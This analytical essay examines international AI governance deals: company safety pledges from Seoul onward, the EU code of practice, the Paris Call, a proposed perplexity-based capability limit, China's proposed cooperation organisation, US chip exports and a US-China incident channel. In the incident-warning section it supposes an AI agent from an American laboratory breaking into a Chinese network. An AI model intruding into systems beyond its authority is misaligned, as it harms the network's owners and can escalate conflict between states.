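In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more demanding promise than any government did. Each promised to publish a framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a system if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, and by March 2025 the independent evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

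Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. In New Delhi, leading companies made lighter promises, mainly to publish aggregate data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

Critics say that companies gain legitimacy from these pledges while committing to little. For Hickok and colleagues, the lasting image of the New Delhi summit was India's prime minister holding hands with a row of mostly American technology executives. Chesterman observes that companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. A company can cite its pledge as a reason that no law is needed, and it loses little if it later breaks the pledge.

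The strongest defense of published promises is that outsiders can check whether companies keep them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish detailed safety information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge it made in Seoul, which Google denied. Legislators can also copy a promise into law. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. The requirement took effect in January 2026. Anthropic supported the bill, so companies do not always oppose specific rules.

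This criticism applies more to New Delhi than to Seoul. The Seoul pledge changed what companies published and gave critics a standard to hold them to. It is much harder to show that the pledge made any company delay or withhold a system.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union had more to bargain with because it could fine companies that sell AI to its 450 million people. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models may pose systemic risks. The law presumes such risks when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that break these rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

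The law describes the duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the law. One that doesn't must show that its own methods are adequate and may face more requests for information. The European Commission also said it could take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

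Suppose a company would spend €12 million a year proving compliance by its own method and €8 million by following the code. Signing saves it €4 million a year. Signing also adds little constraint, because the law would bind the company either way and its only real alternative is to leave the European market. The summits could not make it more expensive for companies to stay out.

Companies also gained influence over norms. The Commission needed their technical knowledge, and they had separate workshops with the independent experts who drafted the code. Some campaign groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code.

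Some companies did not take the easier route. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rules on copyright. These refusals suggest that the companies saw parts of the code as a real constraint, while few of them seem to have seen the summit declarations that way.

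The code is also much more precise than those declarations. For example, a company that signed the safety chapter must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. But the Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how companies behave when following the code is expensive.

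### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

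The companies gave up little, because they can decide when outside testing is appropriate, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already accepted stricter reporting rules in Europe. In return, they appeared beside governments as responsible developers, and they may help define what counts as a serious incident. The Call could still be useful if it brings alerts to countries outside the EU that would not otherwise receive them.

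The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, and they matter more than the states and companies that did. If a Google model caused an incident in Canada, the Call would not entitle the Canadian government to be told or oblige the American government to help. If Google's rivals report their accidents and Google doesn't, the public may conclude that the rivals have more accidents, so the companies that signed have a reason to want Google and Meta to join.

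### A yardstick for limiting capability

Three weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much larger sacrifice, an agreement among AI companies to limit how far their systems may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limit in steps, each time only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

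A language model gives each possible next word a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next in a text of n words, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, and researchers can compare models with people by asking people to guess the next word too.

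On 4 December Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

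An invented example shows what is at stake for each firm.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the agreed text | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Long office tasks completed | 40% | 60% |

If the companies agreed not to go below a perplexity of 5, A would already be past the limit, while B could continue even though its system can do more work. If they limited models to half of the office tasks, B would have to stop and A could continue. Each company would do better under the measure on which its rival was further ahead. The Soviet delegation complained of a similar problem in 1964, when the United States based votes in Intelsat on telephone traffic, which favoured Americans.

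This matters even if OpenAI and Anthropic are both sincere. Kaplan's technical objections could be correct even if another measure would also suit Anthropic better. Anthropic made a small contribution by publishing its figures, which gave its competitors some information about its models. Neither company has yet stopped or slowed any work under such a limit, and if only those two accepted one, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would be free to overtake them.

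### China's open organisation

Many governments have had no part in writing the rules for AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count that found that only the G7 countries took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries took part in none. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It would be open to any sovereign state and would help poorer countries get access to AI and learn to use it.

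Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared this proposal with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They gave each a score for its stated priorities:

(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, and a positive score means more emphasis on sovereignty and development. The scoring also gives one point for each of five institutional features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

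| Body or agreement | Who can join | Priorities | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state | +2.0 | 1 of 5 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 0.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 4 of 5 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 of 5 |

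The clubs ask new members to accept common standards on democracy, rights or safety. A government that already meets them gives up little by joining, but others would have to change their laws or stay out. The Chinese organisation would ask for almost nothing, so even a small benefit would be reason to join. China would gain a large group of friendly governments, some influence over what they regard as normal AI policy, and perhaps customers for its companies.

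The scores reflect these bodies' stated purposes, not what they do. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but their finding on institutional machinery is not flattering to China. As of June 2026 the organisation had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no agreed funding or voting rules. Without a budget, it can offer only the access that China chooses to provide.

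Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese commentators claimed that these partnerships had pushed Washington into talks, though they have an obvious motive to believe this. The number of partners does not show how many received computing power or training.

### American chips and models for partners

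The United States can offer buyers AI technology that few others can supply. In July 2025 President Trump told officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, data-centre equipment, models and security tools. American companies gain customers, and the government hopes to keep those customers from relying on China.

The clearest exchange was between the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. American officials had worried for years about links between China and G42, the UAE's leading AI company. In late 2023 G42 said that it would phase out Chinese equipment because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In May 2025 the two governments agreed to build a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those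 in the UAE. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 to buy Nvidia chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's best processors, subject to security and reporting conditions.

G42 changed its conduct before it received the main benefit, American chips. It also wanted American investment and software, but its choice between American and Chinese suppliers is much better evidence of a trade than a signature on a declaration. Most countries have less money to invest than the UAE and could not expect the same terms.

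The United States can add conditions after a partner has built its data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that such remote access "has been curtailed". Data centres in Asia or the Gulf could therefore have to turn away Chinese customers.

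American models give Washington less leverage than American chips do because the models have more substitutes. Chinese companies release capable, often cheaper models that anyone can download. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that even American companies have begun to use them. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete.

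Most leading American models also run only on computers chosen by their developers, so customers can lose access suddenly. In June 2026 two American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for less than nine hours a year.

The interruption was worldwide, so even customers in countries allied with the United States had no protection. A hospital or ministry that relied on one of these models would have had to switch to another or wait, whether the cause was a technical fault, a company's decision or a government's order. A country that had downloaded a model could have kept using it if it had its own chips and engineers.

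A government offered access in return for accepting safety rules should therefore value that access at less than the price of the service. Suppose access is worth 100 a year to a country, and losing it without warning for 18 days would cost 40 because hospitals and offices would stop working properly. If the country expects this to happen every second year, access is worth about 80 a year on average, even before counting the output lost during the interruption. The supplier could make its offer more valuable by promising notice, compensation or a backup model from another company. A promise of continued service would be hardest to believe from a supplier whose own government might order it to stop.

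### American–Chinese talks on incidents

The United States and China are the two countries that most need to hear about each other's AI accidents. In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying material for nuclear weapons. That claim came from a chatbot's mistake, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Officials noticed the mistake before the boarding, but after military aircraft had taken off.

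Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in May (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents that might threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks.

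Five days later both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The American fact sheet doesn't define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

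A warning system has to overcome governments' reluctance to admit mistakes. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese network. Warning China would expose a weakness, a loss of 20 units to the United States. If China mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack, its response would cause a loss of 1,000. The United States should send the warning if it thinks the chance of that mistake is above 2%. It has much less reason to report an embarrassing accident that nobody could mistake for an attack, even if China could learn from it. An agreed list of reportable incidents would help by making warnings routine, so that sending one would not be a confession.

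By mid-November the two governments had not published such a list. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent expected the next round to also cover methods of testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

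Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major operations by itself. In 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new promise will work. The promise would be hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a drone cannot easily tell whether a person has to approve its next attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

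The United States and China both gained a possible way to avoid an accidental conflict while giving up almost nothing. China also gained recognition as an equal partner in the talks, with Bessent calling the two countries the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". But it received no relief from chip controls, which the Americans tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they developed their own. If so, offering more H200s would do little to persuade China to show restraint.

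In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said that this would need Chinese cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress. The Chinese foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and a state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook. Both of Amodei's aims may make sense for the United States, but China would have to accept restraint while remaining behind, and would gain little besides a lower risk of disaster.

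### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework open to every country could give rules more legitimacy than the Paris Call or an American–Chinese arrangement can.

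The UN has little else to offer the states whose cooperation it most needs. It has no advanced chips to sell, and it can't close a large market to companies that refuse to comply. Chesterman found that when its members discussed AI at a summit in 2024, they did not want an ambitious new institution and had no money for one. The American government has since become more hostile to the idea. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September agreement with China that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

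Guterres cannot make any government meet the deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for it. His successor could still use the date to bring governments together. Anything more than another declaration would require the United States and China to accept outside checks on their companies, which neither has agreed to in any talks since Bletchley.
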